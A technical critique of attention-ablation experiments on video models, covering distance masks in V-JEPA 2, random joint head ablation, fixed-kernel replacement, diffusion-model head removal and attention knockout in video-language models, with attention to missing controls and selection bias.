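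Under the published rule, the number of tubelets left without keys rises from two at $t=4$ to four at $t=5$ and six at $t=6$. At $t=6$, only the first and last tubelets can still exchange information in the masked layers. The direction score nevertheless stays at 0.80. This is plausible because a ball's first and last positions are enough to determine the direction of a straight path, and the layers before the cut had already processed all eight tubelets.

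### Why the spatial results are odd

On a 14 × 14 grid, the farthest any patch can be from one of the four central patches is $7\sqrt{2} \approx 9.9$, so from $s=11$ these central patches have no keys in any time step. In total, 12 of the 196 positions have no keys at $s=11$, and 52 (27%) have none at $s=13$. The $s=13$ mask leaves 5% of all token pairs, which connect opposite ends of the picture.

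Most of the scores barely change between $s=9$ and $s=13$. The direction score goes from 0.92 to 0.88, IntPhys accuracy from 60.6% to 60.8%, and ImageNet accuracy from 33.8% to 33.9%, which is slightly higher than in the intact model.

The pooled direction score is also odd because, if the masks worked as written, it survives without any direct comparison of the ball's positions in the masked layers. The paper doesn't give the camera's field of view, but if the picture just covers the eight-metre floor, each patch spans 57 centimetres and the fastest ball moves about 7 patches between the first tubelet and the last. With $s=9$, no token on a ball can then attend to that ball at any other time. A wider view would make the ball's path even shorter in patches.

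There are at least three ways to explain the small effects:

- The cut may cover few layers, so that the rest of the network makes up for it.
- The masks may apply only to the local heads. Joseph and colleagues write in one place of suppressing local attention in the zone, and in another of suppressing the local processing "of these heads".
- The spatial mask may apply only within each time step, as the label "temporal preserved" suggests. A patch could then still attend to its neighbours in the other seven tubelets, and none would run out of keys.

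The last explanation fits the ImageNet score well, but it doesn't easily explain why the score for single patches falls from 0.72 to below zero. A patch that could still attend to everything in seven of the eight tubelets should be able to pick up the ball's direction from them. The low single-patch score is easier to explain if the masks covered only some heads or layers. Direction spreads across patches in the zone, so disrupting attention there could leave it scattered while the average over all patches still contained it.

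### Two readings of the combined mask

The lowest threshold pair, $s=3$ and $t=1$, produces the most dramatic result in the study. Joseph and colleagues describe the combined runs as "both knocked out", which most naturally means that they removed every token that is near in space or near in time. The other reading is that they removed only tokens near in both. The two masks are very different in size. Spatial distance alone removes a share of 0.123 of all pairs and temporal distance alone 0.344, which gives

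$$1 - (1-0.123)(1-0.344) \approx 0.42 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.123 \times 0.344 \approx 0.04$$

If the combined mask removes tokens that are near in either space or time, it cuts everything that the two single masks cut. With $s=3$ alone, a token can still attend to distant positions in its own and adjacent time steps, and direction stays at 0.95. With $t=1$ alone, it can still attend to nearby positions at more distant times, and direction stays at 0.94. The combined mask would block both routes, and direction falls to 0.14 under it. The natural interpretation is that the routes are redundant, so V-JEPA 2 can get direction through either one but fails when both are cut. Distribution shift could also explain the drop, because the combined mask removes more of a local head's attention than either single mask does, and renormalisation amplifies whatever is left.

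If the combined mask removed only tokens near in both respects, the result is hard to explain as lost information. Each single mask would already remove all of those connections and many others, yet leave direction almost intact. The combined mask could do far more damage while removing fewer connections if the extra connections it keeps became harmful once the nearest tokens were gone, for example because renormalisation gave them too much weight. In that case, 0.14 would measure the harm done by the surviving connections and would be weak evidence of what the local ones contribute.

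In all six combinations, direction and ImageNet accuracy are both lower than under either corresponding single mask, as expected if the combined mask removes more. IntPhys accuracy doesn't fit this pattern as well. It is 51.9% with $t=3$ alone but 56.4% when $s=7$ is added, and the same reversal occurs at the next two pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 6.1 and 7.3 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so noise might explain one such gap, but three in a row are a reason to check the code.

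On either reading, the combined mask doesn't test local attention alone, because the larger version also removes some long-range attention. It blocks attention between tokens in the same time step even when they are at opposite sides of the picture, and between tokens at the same position even when they are at opposite ends of the clip.

### Is a still image a fair control?

Joseph and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy to show that their masks don't damage the encoder in general. ImageNet contains photographs, so for V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues turned each one into a clip by repeating it for 16 frames. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the original V-JEPA paper, did the same but noted that two frames would be enough, because they fill one tubelet.

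Joseph and colleagues don't say which they chose, but the scores rule out the two-frame version. Accuracy falls steadily from 33.3% to 25.6% across the six temporal masks. With a single tubelet, every token would be at temporal distance zero from every other, so all six masks would remove the same connections and produce the same accuracy. The clips must therefore have had several tubelets, presumably the usual eight.

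In such a clip, all eight tubelets show the same picture. When the temporal mask removes the nearby ones, the distant ones still supply the same content. To see how completely this can hide the cut, let $v_p$ be the value vector of patch $p$, which starts out the same in every tubelet, and suppose a head's attention is the product of a spatial pattern $a_p$ and a temporal pattern $b_\tau$, each of which sums to one. If the mask leaves the set of tubelets $K$, the renormalised output is

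$$o' = \frac{\sum_p \sum_{\tau \in K} a_p\, b_\tau\, v_p}{\sum_p \sum_{\tau \in K} a_p\, b_\tau} = \sum_p a_p\, v_p$$

which is exactly the intact output. The temporal mask does nothing to this head on a still clip, however many tubelets it removes, as long as at least one remains. On a moving clip, the values differ between tubelets, and the same mask changes the output. Real heads don't factor this neatly, and the tubelets may drift apart somewhat in later layers, which may be why ImageNet accuracy does fall by 3.4 points at $t=3$.

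The temporal mask can do much less harm when the input is a still image than when it is a moving ball. Punzo and colleagues note of their own control that repeating a frame removes all variation over time while keeping the format of the input. This suits their purpose, which is to measure how well a probe can do from appearance alone, but it makes a repeated frame too easy a test for general damage from a temporal cut.

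The control is more informative for the spatial mask if that mask removes a patch's neighbours at every time step, because no other tubelet can replace them. Steady ImageNet accuracy would then be evidence that the classification doesn't depend on the removed connections. If the mask applies only within a time step, the other seven tubelets still contain copies of the missing neighbours, so the control is weak here too.

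A fairer control would use moving clips and a variable that doesn't depend on the connections under test. The ball's speed is a good candidate because it can be decoded from the early layers onwards and is available for the same 392 clips. If a mask destroyed direction but left speed readable, it would be much less likely that the mask was disrupting the processing of moving input in general. Recognising an object in a moving clip would also work as a control. Joseph and colleagues don't report results for either task under ablation.

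### Which layers, which probe and which comparison

The February 2026 version of the paper omits details that affect the interpretation, identifying the masked layers only as the Physics Emergence Zone, without layer numbers, and not saying which layer the probes read. The unmasked model's accuracy on IntPhys is 78.3% in the ablation experiment but reaches 85 to 95% in the same study's layer-by-layer results. The difference could be explained by probes that read the final layer, where the information has declined, or by a different kind of probe. If the probes did read the final layer, a dozen or more unmasked layers after the zone could have rebuilt the ball's direction from its positions, so the high scores under the single masks wouldn't show that the zone is unimportant.

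Joseph and colleagues also don't say whether they used frozen or refitted probes. This matters most for the score of 0.14. They found that direction could already be decoded moderately well with a pooled probe before the zone, and *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports 96% accuracy by layer 4. Cutting attention doesn't erase anything from the residual stream, so V-JEPA 2's failure to compute direction in the masked layers can't by itself explain a score close to zero. Something must also have made the earlier direction information undetectable to the probe. The altered attention may have added enough misleading information to obscure it, later layers may have overwritten it, or a frozen probe may not have worked on the new vectors. Using a refitted probe immediately after the last masked layer would help to separate these cases.

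The paper also reports no control ablation. Applying the same masks in layers well before or after the zone would test whether the effect is specific to the zone, and removing equally many connections to distant tokens would test whether it is specific to local attention. Without these controls, the results can't distinguish whether local attention matters specifically in the zone, local attention matters in all layers, or any large cut in the zone matters. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* did include matched controls for a different intervention. Removing its direction features at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random ones. That result supports the claim that those features matter, but not any claim about the attention that produced them.

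The paper by Joseph and colleagues later appeared at ICML, and Meta published it in July 2026. The ICML abstract still lists targeted attention ablations among the methods but gives no result from them, and Meta's page for the paper provides no code. Anyone with the code could easily settle the unresolved questions about the masks by printing the mask for one central patch at $s=11$ and for one token in the fourth tubelet at $t=4$, then counting the remaining keys.

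### Do the two abilities share the same attention?

From these results, Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and the judgements about physics rely on a shared mechanism, local attention in the zone. But the mask that most harms one ability is not the one that most harms the other. The $t=3$ mask leaves IntPhys with about 7% of its original above-chance performance, while direction keeps 86% of its $R^2$. The combined mask with $s=3$ and $t=1$ leaves IntPhys with 41% and direction with 14%.

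A shared mechanism could produce that pattern. The model can recover direction along a straight path from distant frames, but it may need to compare closer frames when an object vanishes for a moment, so the same heads could be replaceable for the first task but not the second. It is equally possible that the two tasks rely on separate heads in the same layers. To distinguish these explanations, Joseph and colleagues would need to mask individual local heads, or small groups of them, and check whether the same ones matter for both direction and IntPhys.

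Joseph and colleagues claim only to measure "coarse causal influence", not to have found a complete circuit. They add that their rolling balls may not reflect how V-JEPA 2 represents physics in natural video, and that models which generate video may work differently. Within those limits, the data support the claim that attention in the zone matters for IntPhys, because masks that barely affect ImageNet, such as $s=1$ and $t=2$, remove 25 and 64 correct IntPhys answers respectively. The evidence is weaker for direction. The pooled score holds up under each individual mask, and the one result that suggests dependence on local attention comes from the mask whose definition is least clear.

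## Worked case: ablating attention heads singly and in sets

Removing whole heads avoids any doubt about which connections a distance mask covers, since each head is either removed or kept. But removing one head rarely makes a visible difference, so Yang and colleagues removed 96 of the 384 heads at a time from video encoders. They then tested how much of the damage comes from losing each head's clip-specific attention pattern.

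### Why one head rarely makes a difference

Part of the problem is measurement. Suppose an encoder recognises actions 60 percentage points better than chance and all 384 heads contribute equally. Removing one head would lower accuracy by 0.16 points. Yang and colleagues score most of their tasks on 280 test videos, where each video accounts for 0.36 points, so a loss of that size would usually go undetected.

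Other heads can also make up for the missing one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies vision-language models whose stored knowledge conflicts with the picture, and compares removing a group of heads with removing each head alone. In Qwen-VL 7B, where the group had 21 heads, 85.5% of the examples whose answer changed when the whole group was removed kept their answer whichever single head was missing. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so how widely a function is spread across heads depends on the model. Removing single heads still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

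Even measuring the logits may not identify any one head as important. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, blocked the flow from image to text in one head at a time while LLaVA-1.5-7B named the main object in a picture. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's logit.

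### Removing random sets

Random joint ablation removes many heads at once, repeats this with different random sets, and compares the heads by the average damage in the trials that included them. In each of 3,000 trials, Yang and colleagues removed a random 25% of the heads by mean ablation, extracted the video features again, and refitted a linear probe on the average of the output tokens. A head's importance is

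$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n=1}^{3000} \mathbf{1}[h \in S_n]\, D(S_n)$$

where $S_n$ is the set removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the resulting drop in accuracy, and $N_h$ is the number of trials that removed head $h$, about 750.

This method gets around redundancy. Suppose two heads carry the same information, and accuracy drops by 20 points only if both are removed. Removing either one alone does not lower accuracy. In the random trials that remove one of them, the other is also removed about a quarter of the time, so this effect lowers accuracy by an average of 5 points. In trials that remove a given unrelated head, the average drop from this effect is only 1.2 points, because both members of the pair must be among the other 95 removed heads. Both members of the pair therefore rank above the unrelated head.

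The method works less well for larger groups. If any one of five heads is enough, accuracy drops only when all five are missing. $D$ then averages 0.07 points for a member of the group and 0.02 for an unrelated head. If $D$ varies by 3 points from trial to trial, an average over 750 trials has a standard error of about 0.1 points, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.05.

$I(h)$ also includes damage from the other 95 heads in each trial. If the heads' separate effects $\theta_h$ simply add up to a total of $T$, then on average

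$$I(h) = 0.75\,\theta_h + 0.25\,T$$

The second term is the same for every head, so only differences in importance are meaningful. Kim, Kang and colleagues instead use a linear regression that predicts the answer's logit from a list of which heads are present. Its fit also shows how well the assumption of additive effects holds. In all ten of their models, the regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average.

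In 2024, Kowal, Dave and colleagues used random joint removal in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* to rank "concepts" in video transformers. These concepts are groups of similar regions, found by clustering the keys inside each head. Each random mask removed a large share of the concepts across all layers at once. The paper's appendix gives 4,000 masks for most models and 8,000 for TCOW, a model that tracks hidden objects. To check a ranking, they removed the least important concepts first and scored how well performance held up. With the same concepts from VideoMAE, the score was 0.61 for the ranking from joint masking and 0.30 for the ranking from single masking. For TCOW the scores were almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.27.

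As printed, their formula divides the summed damage by the total number of trials, so a concept that happens to appear in more masks gets a higher score. Dividing by $N_h$ instead, as Yang and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### Top-ranked heads and local heads

Yang and colleagues compared the Large versions of V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2. Their Action task has ten classes from the Something-Something V2 dataset, such as throwing, folding and pouring. The Object task has nine activities with musical instruments from UCF101. The Direction task is to tell whether someone pushes or pulls an object to the left or to the right, and the Outcome task is to tell whether an action succeeded. They ranked the heads on Action and removed the top or bottom 96. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

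| Encoder | Heads removed | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Top 96 | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA | Bottom 96 | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Top 96 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Bottom 96 | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | Top 96 | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| VideoMAE | Bottom 96 | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
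| VideoMAE V2 | Top 96 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Bottom 96 | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

In V-JEPA, the top heads for Action matter for every task. A separate ranking on Object shares 57 of its top 96 heads with the Action ranking, against 24 expected by chance. Ablating the top Action heads may hurt Direction most. Direction has two options, so V-JEPA's accuracy can't have been more than 50 points above chance, and the loss of 31.1 points is at least 62% of that margin. The loss of 34.3 points on the ten-way Action task could be as little as 38% of the margin there. But the same heads matter for recognising instruments, so the result doesn't show that they specifically carry information about direction.

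Removing V-JEPA's 96 most spatially local heads lowered its Action score by 43.6 points, 9.3 more than removing the top 96. That difference equals 26 test videos and is unlikely to be chance, because its standard error is about 2 to 3 points, depending on how many individual answers differ between the two conditions. Removing the local heads also did more damage on Action in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, while in VideoMAE the two sets did about equal damage.

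If the heads' effects were additive and the ranking were accurate, ablating the top 96 would do at least as much damage as ablating any other 96. The local heads evidently have a joint effect that their individual scores don't capture. Random trials are unlikely to reveal this because a random set of 96 contains about 24 of the 96 most local heads, and hardly ever more than 36, so most of the local heads are still working in every trial.

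Heads with a short reach may matter so much because they pass information from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues kept either the more local half of V-JEPA's heads or the longer-range half, changed the central token of the input by 2% of its length, and measured how strongly the 52 tokens at the edge of the same time step responded. The response was stronger with the long-range half in early layers but with the local half in deeper layers, so a change can travel far through many short steps. The experiment measures sensitivity, though, and a strong response may contain nothing useful for the task. The response with the long-range half may also be weak because removing the local heads damaged the network in general.

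### Fixed kernels in place of attention

Mean ablation stops a head from moving any information about the clip. It therefore can't distinguish a head that always collects from its neighbours from one that picks out the relevant token in each clip. Yang and colleagues separated these by giving the removed heads fixed attention weights. For each head, they averaged the attention matrix over the training videos. They then averaged again over all pairs of tokens with the same displacement in time, height and width, which gives a kernel $K_h$. The new weights are

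$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{K_h(p_j - p_i)}{\sum_m K_h(p_m - p_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the position of token $i$ in time and space. With 8 time steps and a 14 × 14 grid, the kernel has 15 × 27 × 27 = 10,935 values, in place of about 2.5 million weights that change with every clip. The value vectors still come from the current clip, so the head continues to move information but no longer chooses where to get it.

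| Heads replaced in V-JEPA | Loss under mean ablation | Share of loss recovered | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 most spatially local | 43.6 | 56% | about 19 |
| Top 96 by importance | 34.3 | 27% | about 25 |

For the 96 most temporally local heads, the kernels recovered 75% of the loss. With 280 test videos, each of these shares is uncertain by very roughly 7 percentage points, so the gap between 56% and 27% is fairly secure, but the gap between 75% and 56% is less so.

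The two sets in the table switch order once the kernels are in place. Much of the local heads' contribution comes from collecting information in a fixed pattern, while the top-ranked heads seem to depend more on attention that varies with the input. The replacement is better evidence about routing than the ablation alone because it restores one specific part of what the head did.

The part that the kernels don't recover is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from attention that adapts to the clip, but some may come from a fixed pattern that differs between the centre and the edge of the picture, which a shared kernel averages away. Averaging over clips also produces broader patterns than the head normally uses, which may give later layers unfamiliar input.

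The recovered part is also ambiguous, because a head that attends mostly to the query's own position counts as local too. For such a head, the kernel mostly restores the processing of each token's own content and transfers little between tokens. A control in which each token attends only to itself would measure how much of the recovery comes from this processing, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

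Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, ran that control in text models. They replaced every attention matrix with a constant one and trained a classifier on the frozen model's vectors. Averaging each head's attention over many texts, without sharing weights across positions, cost only 8% of performance on average over six models and six tasks. For the base version of RoBERTa, they also tried other constants:

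| Attention weights | Finding names | Judging grammar | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Average over texts | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Declining with distance | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Zero | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

On finding names, letting tokens attend only to themselves is no better than zeroing the heads, so the improvement with the averaged weights must come from other tokens. A similar result in V-JEPA would greatly strengthen the conclusion about local heads. Measured from the zero row, the averaged weights recover 91% for finding names, 58% for grammar and 25% for inference. Yang and colleagues report recovery only for Action, and there is no reason to expect the same shares on Direction.

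### Retraining only the MLPs

In the second follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept only the lower-ranked half of V-JEPA's heads and continued training the model on its original objective, predicting the features of hidden regions. They updated only the MLPs in the encoder and predictor. They trained without labels for one pass through Something-Something V2, which took 2,639 steps of 64 clips each. Accuracy on Action and Object partly recovered.

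A linear probe refitted before this training could already use any linearly readable information. The recovery therefore suggests that the remaining heads still delivered relevant information, but that the old MLPs left it in a form the probe couldn't read. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues zeroed a layer's MLP and ranked that layer's heads again. Some heads changed rank substantially in each of the six layers they tested, so a head's importance depends partly on what the next MLP does with its output.

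However, retraining the MLPs can change the routing. The surviving heads keep their weights $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but they compute queries and keys from vectors that the new MLPs have changed, so they may attend to different tokens. To rule this out, a researcher could record each clip's attention weights before retraining and keep using them. Extra training on Something-Something V2 might also help by itself, since the Action videos come from that dataset. Recovery on Object, which uses other videos, suggests that the extra training isn't the whole explanation.

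### When accuracy rises after an ablation

Ablating V-JEPA 2's bottom 96 heads raised its score by 12.9 points on Action, but by between 0 and 3.2 points on the other tasks. These heads may have been interfering with the others. Kadem and Zheng report that some studies of language models found such harmful heads.

Ordinary sampling error can't explain the gain if the set of heads was fixed in advance. Let $b$ be the number of test videos that become correct and $c$ the number that become wrong. With $n = 280$ videos, the standard error of the change is

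$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The gain of 12.9 points is a net increase of 36 videos answered correctly. If between 36 and 100 answers changed in total, the standard error is 2.0 to 3.5 points, and the gain is at least 3.7 standard errors. The gain of 3.2 points on Direction is a net increase of nine videos. If 60 answers changed, its standard error is 2.8 points, so the gain may well be due to chance.

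But the set of heads wasn't fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a single fixed test set for each task, so they apparently ranked the heads on the same 280 Action videos they then used to measure the gain. The bottom heads are the ones whose removal happened to suit those videos. Running 3,000 trials doesn't correct for this, because every trial uses the same videos.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that no head makes any difference on new videos, but that removing a head shifts the score on these 280 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Removing 96 heads at random would shift the score by about 1 point, which nobody would notice. The lowest quarter of a normal distribution lies on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, so removing the 96 lowest-ranked heads would raise the score by

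$$96 \times 1.27 \times 0.1 \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

This assumes that the shifts add up and that the ranking finds them exactly, so their real effect would be smaller. Still, selection could plausibly produce much of the 12.9-point gain. The results across tasks are also consistent with selection. Averaged over the four encoders, removing the bottom 96 heads raises Action by 7.9 points and the other three tasks, whose scores were not used in the ranking, by 1.9.

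Selection probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because VideoMAE V2 improves by 8.9 points on Direction even when heads are ranked on Action. Another possible explanation is that the probe overfits easily, since it is trained on 720 videos with 1,024 numbers each, and removing heads may remove variation that it would otherwise have fitted by mistake. In that case, the gain wouldn't show that the heads harm the encoder.

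The top 96 heads also benefit from selection, so their 34.3-point effect in V-JEPA is probably somewhat too large. Yang and colleagues chose the local heads by their reach, without looking at accuracy, so selection did not inflate the 43.6-point effect. A fairer comparison would probably widen the gap. Ranking the heads on one set of videos and scoring them on another would remove the bias, and Something-Something V2 has more than 220,000 videos, enough for both sets.

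Kowal and colleagues pruned heads from a VideoMAE model trained to classify actions. They ranked the heads on training videos and measured accuracy on separate validation videos, for six classes in which something spills or tips over. Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4%, and with half removed it was 37.8%. The model kept its own classifier, so a refitted probe can't explain the gain either.

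A simpler possible explanation than interference between heads is that pruning made the model more likely to answer "spilling", whatever the video shows. The model chooses among all the classes in the dataset, but the accuracy covers only six, so this bias could raise the score if the validation videos come only from those six, as the description suggests. The same concern applies to their finding that VideoMAE improved as they removed up to 70% of the least important concepts, because they measured that on one target class at a time, and a model that always named the target class would score 100%. Counting how often the pruned model wrongly gives the target answers on videos of other classes would test this.

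### Ablating heads in a video diffusion model

A video diffusion model runs the same network many times to turn noise into a video, so the researcher also has to choose at which steps to remove a head. Li and colleagues studied the small version of Wan2.1, which has 30 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each and takes 50 denoising steps. The bouncing ball's path appears in the attention maps within about the first five steps.

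They used two different measures of a head's effect. For the first, they estimated each head's contribution separately at each of the first five steps, based on mean ablation. They didn't run the ablations one by one but used a linear approximation,

$$c(h) \approx (\bar o^h - o^h)^\top\, \nabla_{o^h} \mathcal{L}$$

where $\bar o^h$ is the head's average output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prompt still shapes the model's prediction in the area of the ball. This covers all the heads with one forward and one backward pass. But it describes small changes to one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only jointly. For the second measure, they zeroed whole sets of heads at all 50 steps and looked at the resulting videos.

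The two measures sometimes disagree. Zeroing the heads that had a high estimated contribution but whose attention didn't follow the ball left the ball's shape and path unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that a large estimated contribution doesn't necessarily mean that a head affects the path. That may be right, but the measures differ in the replacement, the number of steps and the number of heads removed together, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. The result is more convincing for heads whose attention did follow the ball but whose estimated contribution was low. Zeroing them shifted the ball's starting position slightly but didn't change its path, so an attention map that traces the motion doesn't identify the heads that produce it.

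Removing a head at every step also does not show whether the head helps to set the path in the first five steps or to maintain it in the other 45. Ablating it only in steps 1 to 5, and then only in steps 6 to 50, would separate the two effects. But ablating the head early still changes the input to every later step, so a small initial error may grow into a collapsed path by the end.

Guidance adds one more choice. At each step, Wan2.1 makes one prediction with the prompt, $u_+$, and one without it, $u_-$, and by default combines them as

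$$u = u_- + 5\,(u_+ - u_-)$$

If an ablation changes only the prediction with the prompt by $\Delta$, the combined prediction changes by $5\Delta$. If it changes the predictions with and without the prompt by $\Delta$ each, the combined prediction changes by $\Delta$. The same ablation can therefore look five times as strong when the researcher applies it only to the prediction with the prompt.

Li and colleagues judged the effects by eye and illustrated them with two prompts, a bouncing ball and a sliding block. Measuring the object's position in each frame over many random seeds would show how often the path collapses. They also ablated only the cross-attention from the video to the prompt. Video tokens exchange information between frames through self-attention, whose attention weights Li and colleagues analysed without removing any heads.

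## Worked case: blocking frame-to-frame and video-to-text attention in video-language models

When Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames in the first half of a video-language model, accuracy fell by 18.0 to 60.8 points, depending on the task. Accuracy hardly fell when Gou and colleagues blocked this attention in every layer of four other models. Both groups used attention knockout, and most of the difference between their results probably comes from the questions they asked the models and from which answers they counted.

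### What training on video changes

Kim and colleagues used five tasks from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are hard to answer from a single still scene. In Action Antonym, the options are opposites, such as putting a jacket on and taking it off. Action Sequence asks which of two actions came first, and Scene Transition asks which of two scenes came first. Reversing the clip would make the other option correct in these three tasks. Moving Direction asks which way an object travels. Object Count asks, for example, how many metal objects are moving when the video begins.

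The researchers took LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had been trained only on images and text, and trained it further on 874,000 video samples, keeping the image encoder fixed. In both the original and video-trained models, they then blocked video tokens from attending to earlier frames, nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the video-trained model, blocking early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer on all five tasks. In the original model, the probability barely changed on most tasks.

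Because the two models share an architecture, the comparison makes it less likely that blocking this attention harms every such model, however it was trained. It is weaker evidence that video training created the ability to compare frames, because the original model may mostly guess on these questions. If so, its accuracy would have little room to fall when the attention is blocked.

When Kim and colleagues blocked layers 1 to 16, the model's free-form answers described a person sitting down on a chair instead of standing up, and a purple sphere moving left instead of right. A broken model would be more likely to produce nonsense, so these answers suggest that the model still recognised the content but lost the order of events. These are single examples, though, and the two tasks with the largest losses, Moving Direction and Object Count, may not be typical. Their example questions are about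 simple shapes such as cubes and spheres, and the model may have learned a particular skill for such clips because its training data included CLEVRER, a dataset of colliding objects.

### From the frames to the answer

Kim and colleagues also blocked the later steps of the route, from the video to the question and from the question to the final position, where the model produces its answer. They averaged the effects over groups of five layers. The table gives the largest average fall in the answer's probability on Action Antonym and the layers where it occurred.

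| Model | Between frames | Video to question | Question to final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-trained | 11.2% (6–10) | 29.1% (11–15) | 28.4% (21–25) |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-trained | 11.5% (11–15) | 35.0% (11–15) | 46.8% (21–25) |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 65.1% (1–5) | 18.5% (11–15) | 19.1% (26–28) |

In all three models, information moves from the video tokens to the question tokens before it moves from the question tokens to the final position. Blocking the final position from attending directly to the video had little effect on multiple-choice questions.

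VideoLLaMA3 depends far more on attention between frames than the other two models do. Guessing between two options would explain a loss of only about 50%, so a loss of 65% means that blocking this attention either pushes VideoLLaMA3 towards the wrong option or stops it from naming an option at all. Part of that loss may therefore come from general damage to the model.

Which words receive the video's information depends on the task. On the three tasks about order, the words of the correct option received information mostly from the video itself. On Moving Direction and Object Count, information about the object went first to the words of the question and from there to the correct option. When Kim and colleagues removed the options and had the model complete a sentence instead, video and text were combined at the final position.

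Cutting attention between frames also changes which video tokens the question attends to. In the intact model, the word "begins" attended to the relevant object at the start of the clip and "ends" to objects at the end. After the cut, both words attended to whatever video tokens were nearest in the sequence. Cutting attention between frames therefore also disrupts the later flow of information from video to question, even though the researchers left those connections in place.

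### Keeping only the identified routes

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the identified routes are sufficient by keeping them and blocking other connections. In the 7B model, they kept attention between frames in layers 6 to 15, from video to question in layers 6 to 20, and from question to final position in layers 16 to 25. They blocked the final position from attending to the video in every layer, and blocked all attention by video and question tokens in the late layers, which suppressed 58% of the connections. As a control, they blocked the same number of connections at random. Unlike the accuracy drops above, these scores cover all the questions in each benchmark. TOMATO is another benchmark of reasoning about time.

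| Model | Connections kept | TVBench: intact / routes kept / random | TOMATO: intact / routes kept / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video-trained | 42% | 51.5 / 51.2 / 40.1 | 30.2 / 29.2 / 23.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-trained | 44% | 55.1 / 54.6 / 41.5 | 27.2 / 27.4 / 23.8 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-trained | 40% | 56.0 / 56.0 / 41.0 | 32.2 / 31.2 / 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 57% | 55.2 / 57.2 / 22.2 | 28.0 / 28.7 / 13.9 |

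Keeping only the routes preserves nearly all of the intact model's accuracy, while the random cut does not. Kim and colleagues chose the layer ranges from their results on Action Antonym, which is part of TVBench, so TOMATO is the more independent test. But on TOMATO the intact 13B model scores only 3.4 points higher than it does after the random cut, so a loss from keeping only the routes would be hard to detect. On LongVideoBench, which uses longer videos, the 7B model scored 46.1% intact and 45.5% with only the routes kept. Kim and colleagues report no random control for that benchmark.

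The published counts allow a rough calculation of which connections the 7B model lost. Its 25.7 million connections over 32 layers come to about 803,000 per layer, which implies about 1,270 tokens, 1,152 of them from the video. Eight frames form 28 pairs, so attention between frames accounts for

$$28 \times 144^2 \approx 581{,}000$$

connections per layer, or 72% of the total. Removing these from the 22 layers outside the range 6 to 15 removes about half of all the model's connections. So most of the suppressed 58% are connections between frames, in layers where blocking them had already cost little.

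The random control is much harsher, because it presumably removes the same share of every kind of connection, including those between the words of the question and those from the question to the final position. Under this control, VideoLLaMA3 scores 22.2% on TVBench. Guessing would score at least 25% on the five tasks that Kim and colleagues analysed, which have two or four options. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, the model is doing no better than guessing.

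The existing control shows only that a model can't lose 58% of its connections indiscriminately. A fairer control would keep the same number of each kind of connection but in the wrong layers, for example attention between frames in layers 16 to 25 instead of 6 to 15. If that model also scored 51%, the routes would be sufficient, but the layers wouldn't matter much.

### Why counting only correct answers makes any disturbance look harmful

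Kim and colleagues measured accuracy drops only on questions that the intact model had answered correctly. Any disturbance that changes answers to these questions therefore lowers the score, even if it would correct just as many wrong answers among the excluded questions.

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) scored all their questions, including those the intact model got wrong, so their results show the problem. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 1,600 pairs of Italian sentences, one true and one false, about spatial relations in videos. They then blocked parts of the text from attending to the video in every layer, and reported the change in accuracy and the share of answers that changed. If $r$ answers go from right to wrong and $w$ from wrong to right, these two figures give $w - r$ and $r + w$, so we can solve for $r$ and $w$. The last column below shows what a researcher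 would have found by keeping only the roughly 1,070 questions that the intact model got right.

| Text blocked from the video | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change on all questions | Change on first-correct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 65 | 66 | +0.1 | −6 |
| The model's response | 70 | 64 | −0.4 | −7 |
| Option A | 181 | 101 | −5.0 | −17 |
| The whole prompt text | 305 | 117 | −11.8 | −28 |

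Blocking the instruction ("Choose the correct description") made no real difference to accuracy. Keeping only the questions that the model first got right would have made the blocking appear to lower accuracy by 6 points, while keeping only those it first got wrong would have made it appear to raise accuracy by about 12 points.

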